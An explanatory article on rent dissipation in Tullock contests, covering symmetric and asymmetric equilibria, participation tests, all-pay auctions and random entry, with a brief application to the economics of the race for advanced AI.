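# Rent dissipation and total effort in Tullock contests with many contestants

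## What a Tullock contest is and what counts as dissipation

A Tullock contest is a model of competition in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize and cannot recover what they spend, win or lose. It is named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who set it out in 1980 to study lobbying for government favours. Economists have since used it to describe election campaigns, patent races and arms races. They often call the prize a rent, meaning a benefit that a competitive market would not have provided, such as the profits of a protected monopoly. Rent dissipation is the rivals' combined spending as a share of the prize's value.

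### The lottery

The simplest Tullock contest works like a raffle, a comparison also made in *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017). Each contestant buys as many tickets as they like for a dollar each, the tickets go into a hat, and one is drawn at random to win. Someone who holds 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30% chance of winning. The ticket money does not add to the prize, so every ticket a rival buys makes the tickets already in the hat worth a little less.

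Write V for the value of the prize and xᵢ for the outlay of contestant i, the resources they spend, in the same units as the prize. With n contestants, the expected payoff of contestant i is

payoffᵢ = pᵢ · V − xᵢ, where pᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

The contest success function is the rule that determines pᵢ, the probability of winning. The outlay xᵢ is not multiplied by pᵢ because the contestant pays it win or lose, whereas losers in an ordinary auction pay nothing. The formula assumes that contestants are risk neutral, so they value a one-in-ten chance of $1 million at $100,000.

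How much a contestant should spend depends on what the others spend, so economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of outlays from which no contestant can gain by changing only their own. Suppose two contestants each spend $25 competing for a $100 prize. Each has an even chance of winning, worth $50, and so an expected gain of $25. If one of them spent $35 instead, their chance would rise to 58%, but their expected gain would fall to about $23. If they spent $15, it would fall to $22.50. Neither contestant has a reason to change their outlay, so $25 each is an equilibrium, and together they spend half the prize.

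A contestant's best reply rises with the rival's spending up to a point, then falls. In this example, it peaks at $25, when the rival also spends $25. It is $16 against a rival who spends $64 and zero against one who spends $100 or more.

Tullock's full version adds one parameter. It raises every outlay to a power r, the decisiveness of the contest:

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

Suppose one contestant spends $20 and the other $10. With r = 1, the raffle, the bigger spender has about a 67% chance of winning. With r = 2 the chance is 80%, and with r = ½ it is about 59%. In the limit as r goes to infinity, the bigger spender always wins, and the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid.

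Total outlay depends heavily on how decisive the contest is. In an all-pay auction, contestants have to randomise their outlays, because under any fixed set of outlays a contestant who was about to lose narrowly would add a dollar. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, proved that total outlay then equals the value of the prize on average, for any number of contestants from two upwards. Their result requires risk-neutral contestants who value the prize equally, and no minimum bid. So two people competing for $100 would spend $50 between them in the raffle and $100 on average in the all-pay auction.

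### Where the question came from

In 1954 Arnold Harberger estimated that monopoly cost the United States about 0.1% of its national product. He counted the purchases that high prices prevented, but not the extra money that the remaining customers paid, since the monopolist gained what they lost. Charles Rowley, who edited and introduced Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), recounts that Tullock found such a low number hard to believe and looked for what was missing. In a 1967 paper, Tullock argued that monopoly profits are worth competing for, and he compared this competition to theft. A burglary only transfers wealth, but the burglar's time and tools and the resources that householders put into locks all have other uses.

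That left open how much competing for rents wastes. Anne Krueger addressed this for import licences in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which gave rent seeking its name. Some governments allocated licences in proportion to a firm's capacity, so a firm with idle machines could still profit from adding more. In Krueger's model, people leave farming to compete for licences until the average return in the licensed trade, counting those who get no licence, falls to the farm wage. The labour spent competing is then worth as much as the rents, so in the model the value of the rents measures the waste. Krueger put the rents at 7.3% of national income in India in 1964 and, from import licences alone, about 15% of national product in Turkey in 1968. She described both estimates as rough, and they measure waste only if people do compete for the licences.

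Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, reached the same conclusion for the United States. He imagined ten firms with equal chances of obtaining a monopoly worth $1 million. Each spends $100,000, so together they spend the full $1 million, though only one succeeds. Posner stated that this result requires competition to become the monopolist to drive expected profit down to zero, and that the cost of the resources must not rise as firms use more of them. When he reworked Harberger's figures on this basis, the cost of monopoly rose from 0.1% of national product to 3.4%, almost entirely because he counted the contested profits as waste. He did not trust the inputs to this calculation.

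Tullock's 1980 chapter disputes this step. The reprint, *Efficient Rent Seeking* (Tullock, 2001), begins by observing that full dissipation is "not necessarily true", because average and marginal cost can differ. Suppose Posner's ten firms compete in a raffle, where each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If each spends $100,000, each breaks even on average. If one firm halves its spending, it accounts for $50,000 of the $950,000 total. Its 5.3% chance of winning is worth about $52,600, so it expects to come out $2,600 ahead. When all ten spend $100,000, the average dollar earns a dollar back, but the last dollar each firm spends earns only 90 cents. Every firm therefore has a reason to cut back, so the ten firms' total spending in equilibrium is less than $1 million.

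Krueger and Posner assumed something closer to unlimited entry, where newcomers keep arriving as long as there is any profit to be made. Their answer can hold as a limiting case with very many contestants, but it isn't reliable for a contest with only a few.

In some cases of Tullock's model, rivals seemed to spend more than the prize was worth, which caused a long argument. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, give a short proof that this cannot happen in an equilibrium with fixed outlays. Any contestant can spend nothing and receive nothing, so nobody's equilibrium payoff is negative. The payoffs sum to V minus total outlay, so total outlay cannot exceed V. When contestants randomise, total spending can exceed the prize on a particular occasion, but not on average.

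### The Tullock paradox

Tullock had a further reason to doubt full dissipation, which was that he could not find the money. From 1972 onwards he kept remarking that the rent seeking one could observe, at least in the United States, looked small next to the favours that governments had to give. Cornes and Hartley quote his complaint that the full-dissipation theory can "explain too much". The gap between the large rents and the modest spending is now known as the Tullock paradox. (The name has a second, nearly opposite use: Cato Unbound's *The Political Advocacy Paradox* (2013) applies Tullock's "rent-seeking paradox" to contests in which spending exceeds the prize.)

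Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, review Tullock's own explanations for low spending on rent seeking and largely accept them. One is that politicians in a democracy cannot hand out money openly, so they do it in roundabout ways. Tullock's example was a city that runs near-empty buses to create jobs for bus drivers. Much of the taxpayers' money goes on running the buses, and only the part that reaches the drivers is worth lobbying for. Spending on the contest is then low because the prize is small, although the policy as a whole may be very wasteful. His other explanation is that members of a group free-ride on each other. A tariff helps every firm in an industry, including firms that gave nothing to the lobbying campaign, so each is tempted to let the others pay.

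Posner suggested instead that much of the spending occurs but is hard to see, because most of it goes to failed attempts, such as unsuccessful lobbying campaigns or rejected applications for bank charters. Hillman and Long add that successful rent seekers tend to attribute their success to their own effort and competence, and are unlikely to report what they spent on influence.

It is difficult to decide between Tullock's view that spending is low and Posner's that it only looks low, because nobody has good records of what the losers spent. Researchers have relied on proxies, including the number of lawyers in a population and whether capital cities have more expensive restaurants and golf courses than other places. Hillman and Ursprung find this evidence useful but "limited and impressionistic", which seems fair. Another approach is to use contest theory to calculate how much contestants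 ought to spend relative to the prize, given roughly how many there are, how strong they are and how decisive the contest is. This may show that part of the gap between the prize and observed spending exists because spending more was not worthwhile.

### Outlay and effective effort

So far a dollar has bought every contestant the same amount of effort. In practice one firm may have better lobbyists or engineers than another, so the calculation must distinguish outlay from effective effort. Outlay is what a contestant spends. Effective effort, which determines the chance of winning, is outlay multiplied by productivity, the amount of effort that one unit of outlay buys. Effective effort has several names in the literature, including "effective influence" (Hillman and Long) and "input" (Cornes and Hartley).

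Take a prize of $45 and two contestants who each spend $10. The stronger one gets one unit of effective effort per dollar and the weaker one gets half a unit, so their efforts are 10 and 5. With r = 1, the stronger contestant wins two times in three, for the same money. (These outlays are in fact a Nash equilibrium: neither contestant could do better by changing theirs.)

It is often handier to turn productivity upside down and speak of unit cost, c, which is what a contestant pays for one unit of effective effort. By convention c = 1 for the strongest incumbent, so the weaker contestant in the example has c = 2. If yᵢ stands for effective effort, outlay is cᵢ · yᵢ and the payoff becomes

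payoffᵢ = V · yᵢʳ / (y₁ʳ + y₂ʳ + … + yₙʳ) − cᵢ · yᵢ

Dissipation counts outlay:

rent dissipation = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / V

In the example that is $20 out of $45, or 44%. Dividing total effective effort, 15 units, by the prize would give 33%, which understates what the two contestants spent. Total effective effort can also change when total outlays do not. If a new tool doubled both contestants' productivity, their relative strength, equilibrium outlays and dissipation rate would stay the same, but total effective effort would double.

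Dissipation equals the loss to society only when the effort produces nothing of value to anyone else. Posner gave American airlines as an exception. When fares were regulated, they competed for passengers by improving their service, and travellers valued the improvements, though at less than they cost.

### The race for advanced AI

Economists have begun to model the race for advanced AI as a contest because developers commit large sums before anyone knows who will get there first, a lead in capability improves the odds without guaranteeing a win, and those who fall behind cannot recover what they spent. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a frontrunner's probability of winning rises with its lead, and rises more steeply when the technology is less uncertain, so lower uncertainty acts much like greater decisiveness in Tullock's formula. Other models, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe*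 (2026), connect the AI race to the older economics of research and development races. Leakage, the passing of a developer's models, methods or know-how to others, could change such a contest in more than one way. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that competitors or states may steal a trained model's parameters, and that employees take what they know with them when they change companies. If the recipient was previously too weak to find competing worthwhile, the leak may add a rival. If the recipient was already in the race, the leak lowers its unit cost and brings it closer to the leader. And if others can copy whatever the winner builds, winning is worth less, so everyone should be willing to spend less.

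## Computing total effort when all contestants are equal

When all contestants are equally strong, their total spending as a share of the prize depends only on their number, n, and the decisiveness of the contest, r. The calculation starts with what one contestant gains by spending slightly more.

### The formula

Suppose contestant i adds a dollar to an outlay of xᵢ while everyone else's outlay stays the same. Differentiating Tullock's rule shows that the extra dollar raises their chance of winning by about r · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) / xᵢ. At the best outlay, the last dollar spent brings back exactly a dollar in expected winnings, so

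r · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) · V / xᵢ = 1

Economists call this the first-order condition. It rearranges to

xᵢ = r · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) · V

In a symmetric equilibrium everyone spends the same amount and has a 1/n chance of winning. Putting pᵢ = 1/n into the equation gives

each contestant's outlay = r · (n − 1) · V / n²

total outlay = r · (n − 1) · V / n

rent dissipation = r · (n − 1) / n

If Posner's ten firms competed in a raffle for their $1 million monopoly, each would spend $90,000, for a total of $900,000. Each would have a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth $100,000, which would leave an expected profit of $10,000.

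The table gives results for the raffle (r = 1), all as percentages of the prize.

| Contestants | Outlay of each | Total outlay (dissipation) | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

The total rises with the number of contestants because each new ticket lowers the value of all existing tickets, and the buyer holds a smaller share of those when there are more contestants. The buyer bears half of this loss when there are two contestants, which is a good reason to hold back, but only a tenth when there are ten. Each contestant also has a smaller chance of winning, so individual outlays fall even as the total grows.

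Each added contestant raises total effort by less than the one before, so most of the dissipation in a raffle comes from the first few rivals. The third contestant adds 16.7 percentage points, the fifth adds 5, and the tenth adds about 1.

Outlays are proportional to r, so with r = ½ every outlay in the table would be half as large. Doubling the prize also doubles every outlay, so the prize's value has no effect on dissipation. This is because, under Tullock's rule, nobody's chance changes if everyone multiplies their effort by the same factor. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) recounts a well-known argument that Tullock's rule is the only one that has this property and also meets two other conditions: more effort always improves a contestant's chance, and the relative chances of two contestants do not depend on a third.

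### Where the formula stops working

According to the formula, each contestant's expected payoff is

V/n − r · (n − 1) · V / n²

Each contestant's expected payoff turns negative once r exceeds n/(n − 1), which cannot happen in a raffle but can in a more decisive contest. When r = 1.5, two contestants spend a total of 75% of the prize, and three spend all of it and break even on average. For four, the formula gives 112.5%. If the prize were $100, each would be paying about $28 for a one-in-four chance of winning it. Any of them would do better to spend nothing, so the formula does not give an equilibrium for four contestants.

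The first-order condition is not enough on its own, because it finds the best positive outlay without comparing it with spending nothing. That comparison can matter only when r is above 1, where small outlays barely raise the chance of winning. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, show that for such r, as a contestant facing active rivals spends more, its payoff starts at zero, falls below it, may then climb to a peak, and eventually falls for good. The first-order condition locates the peak, but if the rivals spend enough, even the peak is below zero and the contestant does better by spending nothing.

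There is a simple test for whether competing is worthwhile. Substituting the outlay xᵢ = r · pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) · V into the payoff gives

payoffᵢ = pᵢ · V · (1 − r · (1 − pᵢ))

For r above 1, this is negative unless pᵢ is at least (r − 1)/r. With r = 1.5, a contestant needs at least a one-in-three chance of winning, so no more than three can compete. The limit is eleven contestants with r = 1.1 and two with r = 2.

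Tullock applied the formula outside these limits and so found that rivals would spend more than the prize was worth. With two contestants and r = 3, it gives total spending of 150% of the prize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that the game has no such equilibrium. Tullock was slow to give up the result. Their 1999 paper, *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, quotes his view that "these people do not understand the game", a reaction to experiments in which MBA students played this case and did not overspend on average.

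### When some contestants stay out

If four people want to compete and r = 1.5, some of them may stay out. Perez-Castrillo and Verdier (1992), in *A General Analysis of Rent-Seeking Games*, characterised the equilibria in which everyone's outlay is fixed, and Cornes and Hartley extended their results to contestants of differing ability. When contestants are identical and m of them are active, each active contestant spends r · (m − 1) · V / m². This is the original formula with m in place of n, so the active contestants behave as if the others did not exist.

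With four potential contestants and r = 1.5, there are equilibria with two active contestants and equilibria with three. Suppose two are active and the prize is $100. Each spends $37.50 and expects a profit of $12.50. This profit does not attract a third contestant, because any positive outlay would lose money on average. An outlay of $30, for example, would give the newcomer a 26% chance of winning and an expected loss of about $4. Total spending therefore stays at $75 however many potential contestants remain inactive.

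The limit on active contestants falls as r rises, so total effort can be lower in a more decisive contest. When r = 1.5, three contestants can be active, and their total effort equals the value of the prize. When r = 1.6, only two can be active, and their total effort is 80% of the prize's value. Cornes and Hartley show that for any r above 1 and up to 2, total effort is at least 75% of the prize's value when as many identical contestants are active as the limit allows. Total effort can be lower in equilibria with fewer active contestants.

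The weakness of this solution is that it does not determine which contestants stay out. Each of four identical contestants would prefer to compete, but if all four do, they all expect to lose money. Cornes and Hartley acknowledge that their conclusions assume a good deal of coordination. That assumption is easier to believe when some firms have visibly committed before the others decide.

If r is above 2, there is no equilibrium in fixed outlays, even if some contestants stay out. Each active contestant would need a better than even chance of winning, so there could be only one. But a lone contestant could always win by spending less, so no fixed outlay would be best.

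Contestants then have to play a mixed strategy, meaning they randomise their effort. Baye and colleagues proved that two contestants have a symmetric mixed-strategy equilibrium for every r above 2. More generally, *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that each contestant's expected payoff in the symmetric equilibrium is zero whenever r is at least n/(n − 1), so total outlay equals the prize on average.

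For four contestants and r = 1.5, the theory predicts average dissipation of 100% if all four randomise in the same way, and either 75% or 100% if some stay out and the rest spend fixed amounts.

### Identical bidders in an all-pay auction

The randomising is easiest to follow in the all-pay auction, which Hillman and Samet solved for identical bidders. With two bidders and a $100 prize, each picks an amount between zero and $100, with every amount equally likely. A bid of $30 then wins 30% of the time, so its expected winnings are $30, the same as the bid. This holds for every other bid in the range, so neither bidder can gain by changing how they choose. Each bids $50 on average, so together they spend an average of $100.

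With more bidders, a bid has to beat all the others. Write F(x) for the probability that a given rival bids less than x. A bid of x beats all n − 1 rivals with probability F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, and for every bid to break even,

F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · V = x, so F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1))

As n grows, low bids become much more common. With ten bidders competing for $100, half of all bids are below 20 cents. Occasional large bids bring the average up to $10, so the expected total is still $100.

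The total does not depend on n because competition removes all the expected profit even when there are only two bidders. A bidder who randomises must expect the same payoff from every bid they might make, or they would drop the worse ones. In the symmetric equilibrium, these include bids very close to zero, which almost never win and cost almost nothing. Every bid therefore has an expected payoff of zero, and the bidders together spend as much as they win on average. In a raffle, however, two contestants together keep half the prize as profit, because outspending the rival by a dollar only slightly improves the odds.

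There are also equilibria in which some of the potential bidders always bid nothing. Hillman and Samet found that those who remain still spend the full value of the prize on average, as long as there are at least two of them. They thought that these were the only unequal equilibria. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The All-Pay Auction*, found a continuum of others, all with the same expected total. The theory is therefore much firmer about how much identical bidders spend altogether than about who spends it. (If the bidders differ in how much they value the prize, dissipation need not be complete.)

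### How often rivals spend more than the prize

Since the bidders spend $100 on average, they must sometimes spend more. If one of two bidders bids $70 and the other $60, they have spent $130 on a $100 prize, although neither made a mistake. Baye and colleagues calculated that total spending exceeds the prize exactly half the time with two bidders, and that this frequency falls to 0.44 as the number of bidders grows without limit.

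Showing that contestants were irrational, or that the theory is wrong, would take a run of similar contests in which spending exceeded the prize on average. A single lobbying battle or patent race in which the rivals spent more than the prize was worth is not enough.

Explaining such spending requires a different assumption about behavior, such as that contestants overrate their chances. *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* (2025) shows that if there are enough contestants and they are sufficiently overconfident, their total costs exceed the prize. The more contestants there are, the less overconfidence this requires. Contestants could avoid an expected loss by spending nothing, but they spend because they wrongly expect a profit.

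Contestants may instead settle on whatever behaviour does better than their rivals', rather than maximise their own payoff. A contestant can then benefit from an outlay that loses money, provided it costs the rivals more. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* (2018) studies such behaviour when it is uncertain who will take part. When the chance of taking part is fixed from outside, contestants overspend on average only if r is above 1 and that chance is high enough. When they choose whether to pay to enter, they can overspend on average at any r.

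### When taking part is random

In the cases so far, an extra contestant has either raised expected total effort or left it unchanged. An extra contestant can also lower expected total effort if there is a minimum outlay and nobody wins the prize when nobody competes.

In an all-pay auction with a $100 prize and a $20 minimum bid, for example, bidders sometimes stay out. A $20 bid wins only if everyone else stays out, and bidders stay out just often enough for that bid to break even. With two bidders, each stays out 20% of the time, so 4% of the time both stay out and nobody gets the prize. Since bidders break even on average, their expected total spending equals the expected value of what they win, which is $96.

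With three bidders, a $20 bid wins only if both rivals stay out, so each bidder has to stay out more often, about 45% of the time. All three stay out 9% of the time, and expected spending falls to $91. With ten bidders, it falls to $83. Hillman and Samet show that as the number of bidders grows, the gap between expected spending and the prize approaches the minimum bid, so here the total approaches $80.

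Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2007), in *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking*, found the same effect in contests where the higher outlay doesn't always win. In their model, each contestant decides whether to enter and how much to spend without seeing what the others have done. If r is no higher than n/(n − 1), everyone enters and the ordinary formula applies. Above that level, each contestant enters with some probability q and spends a fixed amount if they do. Entering must have an expected payoff of zero, because otherwise they would always enter or never enter. Average spending therefore equals the value of the prize multiplied by the probability that at least one person enters:

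rent dissipation = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An extra contestant makes everyone else less willing to enter. In this model, q falls enough that the probability of nobody entering rises even though there are more potential entrants, so dissipation falls.

If r = 2, the prize is $100 and there are two contestants, both always enter and spend $50 each. With three contestants, each enters 75% of the time and spends $43.75 when they do, so expected total spending is a little over $98. With ten, each enters about 24% of the time and the expected total is about $94. With a very large number, the expected total settles near $92, and about two and a half contestants enter on average.

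The benefit of lower spending depends on the prize. Nothing is lost when nobody applies for a permit, but when nobody tries to discover a drug, society goes without it. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues call this the "lost treasure" and find that, when the drug is worth as much to society as to the winner, its expected loss exactly offsets the saving in effort.

The fall in spending is also small at moderate levels of decisiveness. With r = 1.5, dissipation drops only from 100% with three contestants to about 98% with very many. With r = 5, it drops from 82% with two contestants to about 57% with very many. But the equilibrium exists only if the minimum outlay is large enough. Otherwise, somebody could enter with a few dollars in the hope that everyone else had stayed out. With three contestants and r = 2, a minimum of about $9 on a $100 prize is enough to prevent this, but with two contestants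 and r = 5, it has to be about $55. Random participation can therefore greatly reduce total effort, but in this model only when the minimum outlay is a large share of the prize.

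## Finding out who competes when abilities differ

In a raffle between equals, everyone competes. When some contestants pay more than others for the same amount of effort, those who pay the most may do best to spend nothing. The outlays then depend only on the contestants who compete, so the first step in the calculation is to identify them.

### A test for each contestant

For the raffle (r = 1), number the contestants in order of unit cost, starting with the lowest. Contestant k is active, meaning that they spend a positive amount in equilibrium, if

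(k − 1) · cₖ < c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

Work down the list until someone fails. That contestant spends nothing, and neither does anyone after them. If m contestants pass, their total effective effort is

Y = (m − 1) · V / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

and each active contestant wins with probability

pᵢ = 1 − cᵢ · Y / V

Their outlay is pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) · V, the same expression as for equals.

Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, showed that unequal valuations discourage those who value a political prize least from competing for it. They used this to explain why few people take part in such contests and why lobbying costs so little relative to the prizes (the Tullock paradox). Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants*, solved the raffle for any number of contestants with different valuations or abilities.

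*Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with four contestants whose unit costs are 2, 3, 3.5 and 4. The contestant with a cost of 4 narrowly meets the condition for competing, since 3 × 4 = 12 is less than the sum of the four costs, 12.5. The other three have lower costs, so all four are active. For a prize of $100, total effective effort is 24 units.

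| Unit cost | Chance of winning | Outlay | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | $24.96 | $27.04 |
| 3 | 28% | $20.16 | $7.84 |
| 3.5 | 16% | $13.44 | $2.56 |
| 4 | 4% | $3.84 | $0.16 |

If the highest cost rises from 4 to 4.5, that contestant drops out, because 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 is more than the sum of all four costs, which is now 13. The other three still compete. The cutoff is a cost of 4.25.

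Franke and colleagues also prove that a contestant is inactive if their cost is at least the sum of the two lowest costs, which gives a quick way to rule people out. In this example that sum is 5, so a contestant with a cost of 4.5 passes the quick check, but they fail the full test. With exactly three contestants the two tests are the same, and *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) states the rule in that form.

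The test also works when contestants value the prize differently, provided each contestant's unit cost is divided by their valuation. Halving a contestant's valuation has the same effect on effort as doubling their unit cost. Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, use this version to work out how much effort online workers will put into each contest a platform might recommend.

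### The share function

Finding the equilibrium from best replies is hard because each contestant's best reply depends on what all the others do. Cornes and Hartley instead work with a single number, total effective effort Y. For each contestant, they calculate the share of Y that the contestant would supply if their effort were a best reply to the others' effort, and they call this the share function.

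In a raffle, a small extra unit of effort raises contestant i's chance of winning by (1 − pᵢ)/Y, which is worth (1 − pᵢ) · V/Y. At the best outlay this equals its cost, cᵢ. Solving for pᵢ gives the share function:

sᵢ(Y) = 1 − cᵢ · Y / V, or zero if that is negative

On a graph this is a straight line. It starts at 100% when total effort is close to zero and reaches zero when Y = V/cᵢ, which Cornes and Hartley call the contestant's dropout value. For someone who has spent nothing, the first unit of effort adds about 1/Y to their chance of winning, which is worth V/Y. If that unit costs V/Y or more, they do best to spend nothing, because in a raffle later units are worth even less. V/Y is therefore the participation threshold for unit cost.

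In equilibrium the shares must add up to 100%, since somebody wins the prize. With costs of 2, 3, 3.5 and 4, a total effort of 20 is too low, because it would give shares of 60%, 40%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 150%. At 24 they add up to exactly 100%. If the highest cost is 4.5 instead of 4, that contestant drops out when total effort reaches 22.2. The other three still want shares adding up to 111%, so total effort must rise further, to about 23.5, and the weakest contestant stays out.

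The shares of the m active contestants add up to m − (c₁ + … + cₘ) · Y/V. Setting this sum equal to 1 gives the expression for Y. The participation threshold is then the sum of the active contestants' costs divided by m − 1.

This also explains why there is only one equilibrium. When total effort is close to zero, every contestant's share is close to 100%, so the shares of two or more contestants add up to more than 100%. As total effort rises, the sum falls continuously until it reaches zero, so it passes through 100% exactly once. That determines total effort, which determines each contestant's share. Cornes and Hartley credit Szidarovszky and Okuguchi with the first proof, which also covers values of r below 1.

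At least two contestants are always active, however unequal they are. If only the leader were active, they could win with a trivial outlay, but then someone else would gain by competing. A contestant with 100 times the leader's unit cost still competes if there are no other rivals, although they win only about 1% of the time.

A contestant stays out only if at least two rivals are stronger, so a single leader, no matter how strong, cannot drive out a group of equal followers. With one leader and two followers who each have a cost of 1, the followers compete if 2 < 2 + c₁, which is true however small the leader's cost c₁ is.

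### Whether a newcomer can compete

Suppose m incumbents all have a unit cost of 1 and a newcomer has a cost of c. The newcomer is active if m · c < m + c, which means that c must be below m/(m − 1). Productivity is the inverse of unit cost, so

newcomer's productivity > (m − 1)/m of the incumbents' productivity

The table gives this minimum and the chance of winning for two newcomers who exceed it, one slightly weaker than the incumbents and one equal to them.

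| Incumbents | Productivity needed | Chance with 95% of incumbents' productivity | Chance with equal productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 50% | 31% | 33% |
| 3 | above 67% | 22% | 25% |
| 5 | above 80% | 13% | 17% |
| 10 | above 90% | 5% | 9% |

Being 5% less productive only slightly lowers the newcomer's chance of winning against two incumbents, but nearly halves it against ten. Against 20, the newcomer would not compete at all. More incumbents mean more total effort, which lowers the value of the newcomer's first unit of effort. In Cornes and Hartley's version of this result, nobody else spends anything once there are enough contestants of the most able type.

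The size of the prize does not appear in the test. A larger prize makes effort more attractive to a weak newcomer, but the incumbents respond by spending proportionally more. (An entry fee would change this, because its size relative to the prize matters.)

When the incumbents' costs differ, the newcomer competes only if its cost is below m/(m − 1) times the average cost of the m active incumbents. In the example with costs of 2, 3 and 3.5, the average is 2.83 and the limit is 1.5 times that, or 4.25, as before.

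A strong newcomer can also drive out existing contestants. If someone with a cost of 2 joins contestants with costs of 2, 3, 3.5 and 4, the participation threshold falls to 3.5 and the two weakest contestants stop spending. The number of active contestants falls from four to three, so the number of potential contestants is a poor guide to how many will compete.

### When the contest is less or more decisive than a raffle

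If r is below 1, nobody drops out. Under Tullock's rule, the effect of an extra dollar on a contestant's chance of winning then grows without limit as their outlay approaches zero, so even a very weak contestant gains by spending a little. For example, suppose two equal incumbents and a newcomer with a quarter of their productivity compete for a $100 prize. The newcomer would stay out of a raffle, but with r = ½ would spend about $6.50 and win 15% of the time.

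Cornes and Hartley are rightly suspicious of this result. They point out that it comes from the particular formula, and that diminishing returns to effort don't imply it. If the return on the first dollar is finite, weak contestants drop out again. A slight change to the formula makes it finite, such as adding a small constant to everyone's effort before raising it to the power r, then subtracting the constant raised to the same power. So the prediction that everyone spends something when r is below 1 shouldn't be taken literally for contestants who are far behind.

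The problem is harder when r is above 1. In a raffle (r = 1), a contestant whose costs keep rising sees their chance of winning fall gradually to zero. With r = 1.5, competing is not worthwhile below a one-in-three chance of winning, so the same contestant drops out abruptly.

Whether a contestant should compete can also depend on who else is already competing. He and colleagues describe three zones of total effort. If total effort is low enough, the contestant must be active, and if it is high enough, they must stay out. In between, either choice may be right. A contestant who is already active supplies part of the total and may be making a profit, but they would lose money by entering if rivals already supplied that same total.

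Suppose r = 1.5, the prize is $100, and one contestant is 20% more productive than three others, who are equal. In one equilibrium, the three equals spend $33.33 each and break even, and the strongest contestant stays out because their effort makes any outlay unprofitable. In another, the strongest contestant and one of the equals spend about $37 each, and the other two stay out. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur. If the strongest contestant were at least a third more productive than the others, however, entering against all three would be worthwhile.

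Even two contestants may also have no equilibrium in fixed outlays. When r = 1.5, this happens if the weaker one has less than about 63% of the stronger one's productivity. The weaker contestant would lose money by competing. But if the weaker one stayed out, the stronger one would cut their outlay to almost nothing, which would make competing worthwhile again, so in any equilibrium at least one of them has to randomise.

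With many contestants, it can be hard even to tell whether an equilibrium in fixed outlays exists. When each contestant can have a different r, He and colleagues show that the difficulty comes from those with r above 1 and up to 2. A program may have to check every combination of these contestants who might be active. Each extra contestant doubles the number of combinations, so thirty produce more than a billion. He and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every large case quickly unless a very wide range of other hard problems can be solved quickly too.

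The other contestants are much easier to handle. Those with r of 1 or less have well-behaved share functions, so a program can guess total effort, add up the shares and adjust the guess until they sum to 1. At most one contestant with r above 2 can be active, so this group adds few combinations to check. For the hard cases, He and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds approximate equilibria, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing their outlay. Bitcoin mining, one of their main motivating examples, can involve hundreds of thousands of contestants, but economists usually model it as a raffle, which is easy to solve.

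### Unequal bidders in an all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, a contestant who is even slightly weaker than two rivals stays out. Suppose three bidders value a prize at $100, $80 and $60. In the equilibrium that Hillman and Riley found, only the top two bid. The $100 bidder picks an amount between zero and $80, with every amount equally likely. The $80 bidder bids nothing 20% of the time and otherwise picks an amount in the same way.

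The $100 bidder then spends $40 on average and wins 60% of the time, for an expected profit of $20, which is the difference between the two highest valuations. The $80 bidder spends $32 on average and breaks even. If the $60 bidder bid $40, they would beat both rivals 30% of the time. That chance is worth $18 to them, so they would lose $22 on average. Any other positive bid would also lose money on average.

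Someone who valued the prize at $79 would stay out too. In a raffle against the same two rivals, anyone who valued the prize at more than about $44 would compete.

Differences in ability have the same effect. In their 1996 paper on the all-pay auction, Baye and colleagues note that a bidder with a higher cost of effort behaves like one who values the prize less. If all three bidders valued the prize at $100, unit costs of effort of 1, 1.25 and 1.67 would produce the same pattern.

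The result requires a clear runner-up. Baye and colleagues show that if one bidder values the prize at $100 and two others value it at $80, there are infinitely many equilibria, some with both $80 bidders active and some with only one. Total spending averages $72 if only one of them bids and about $70 if both use the same strategy. In their example, a consumer group and several firms compete over a utility monopoly. The consumer group has more at stake than any one firm, because a monopoly costs consumers more than it earns the winner.

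The all-pay auction is an extreme case, but a useful guide to contests that are nearly as decisive. *Rent seeking and rent dissipation* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2010) found one particular equilibrium in which some of the auction's results also hold for a broader class of contests, where the highest effort does not always win. *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2015) gives conditions under which every equilibrium has the same payoffs and total spending as the all-pay auction.

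### When contestants do not know each other's strength

Everything so far assumes that contestants know each other's costs and valuations. If they don't, a weak contestant may stay out of a raffle even against a single rival. Schoonbeek and Winkel (2006), in *Activity and inactivity in a rent-seeking contest with private information*, study contests in which one player's valuation is either high or low and only that player knows which.

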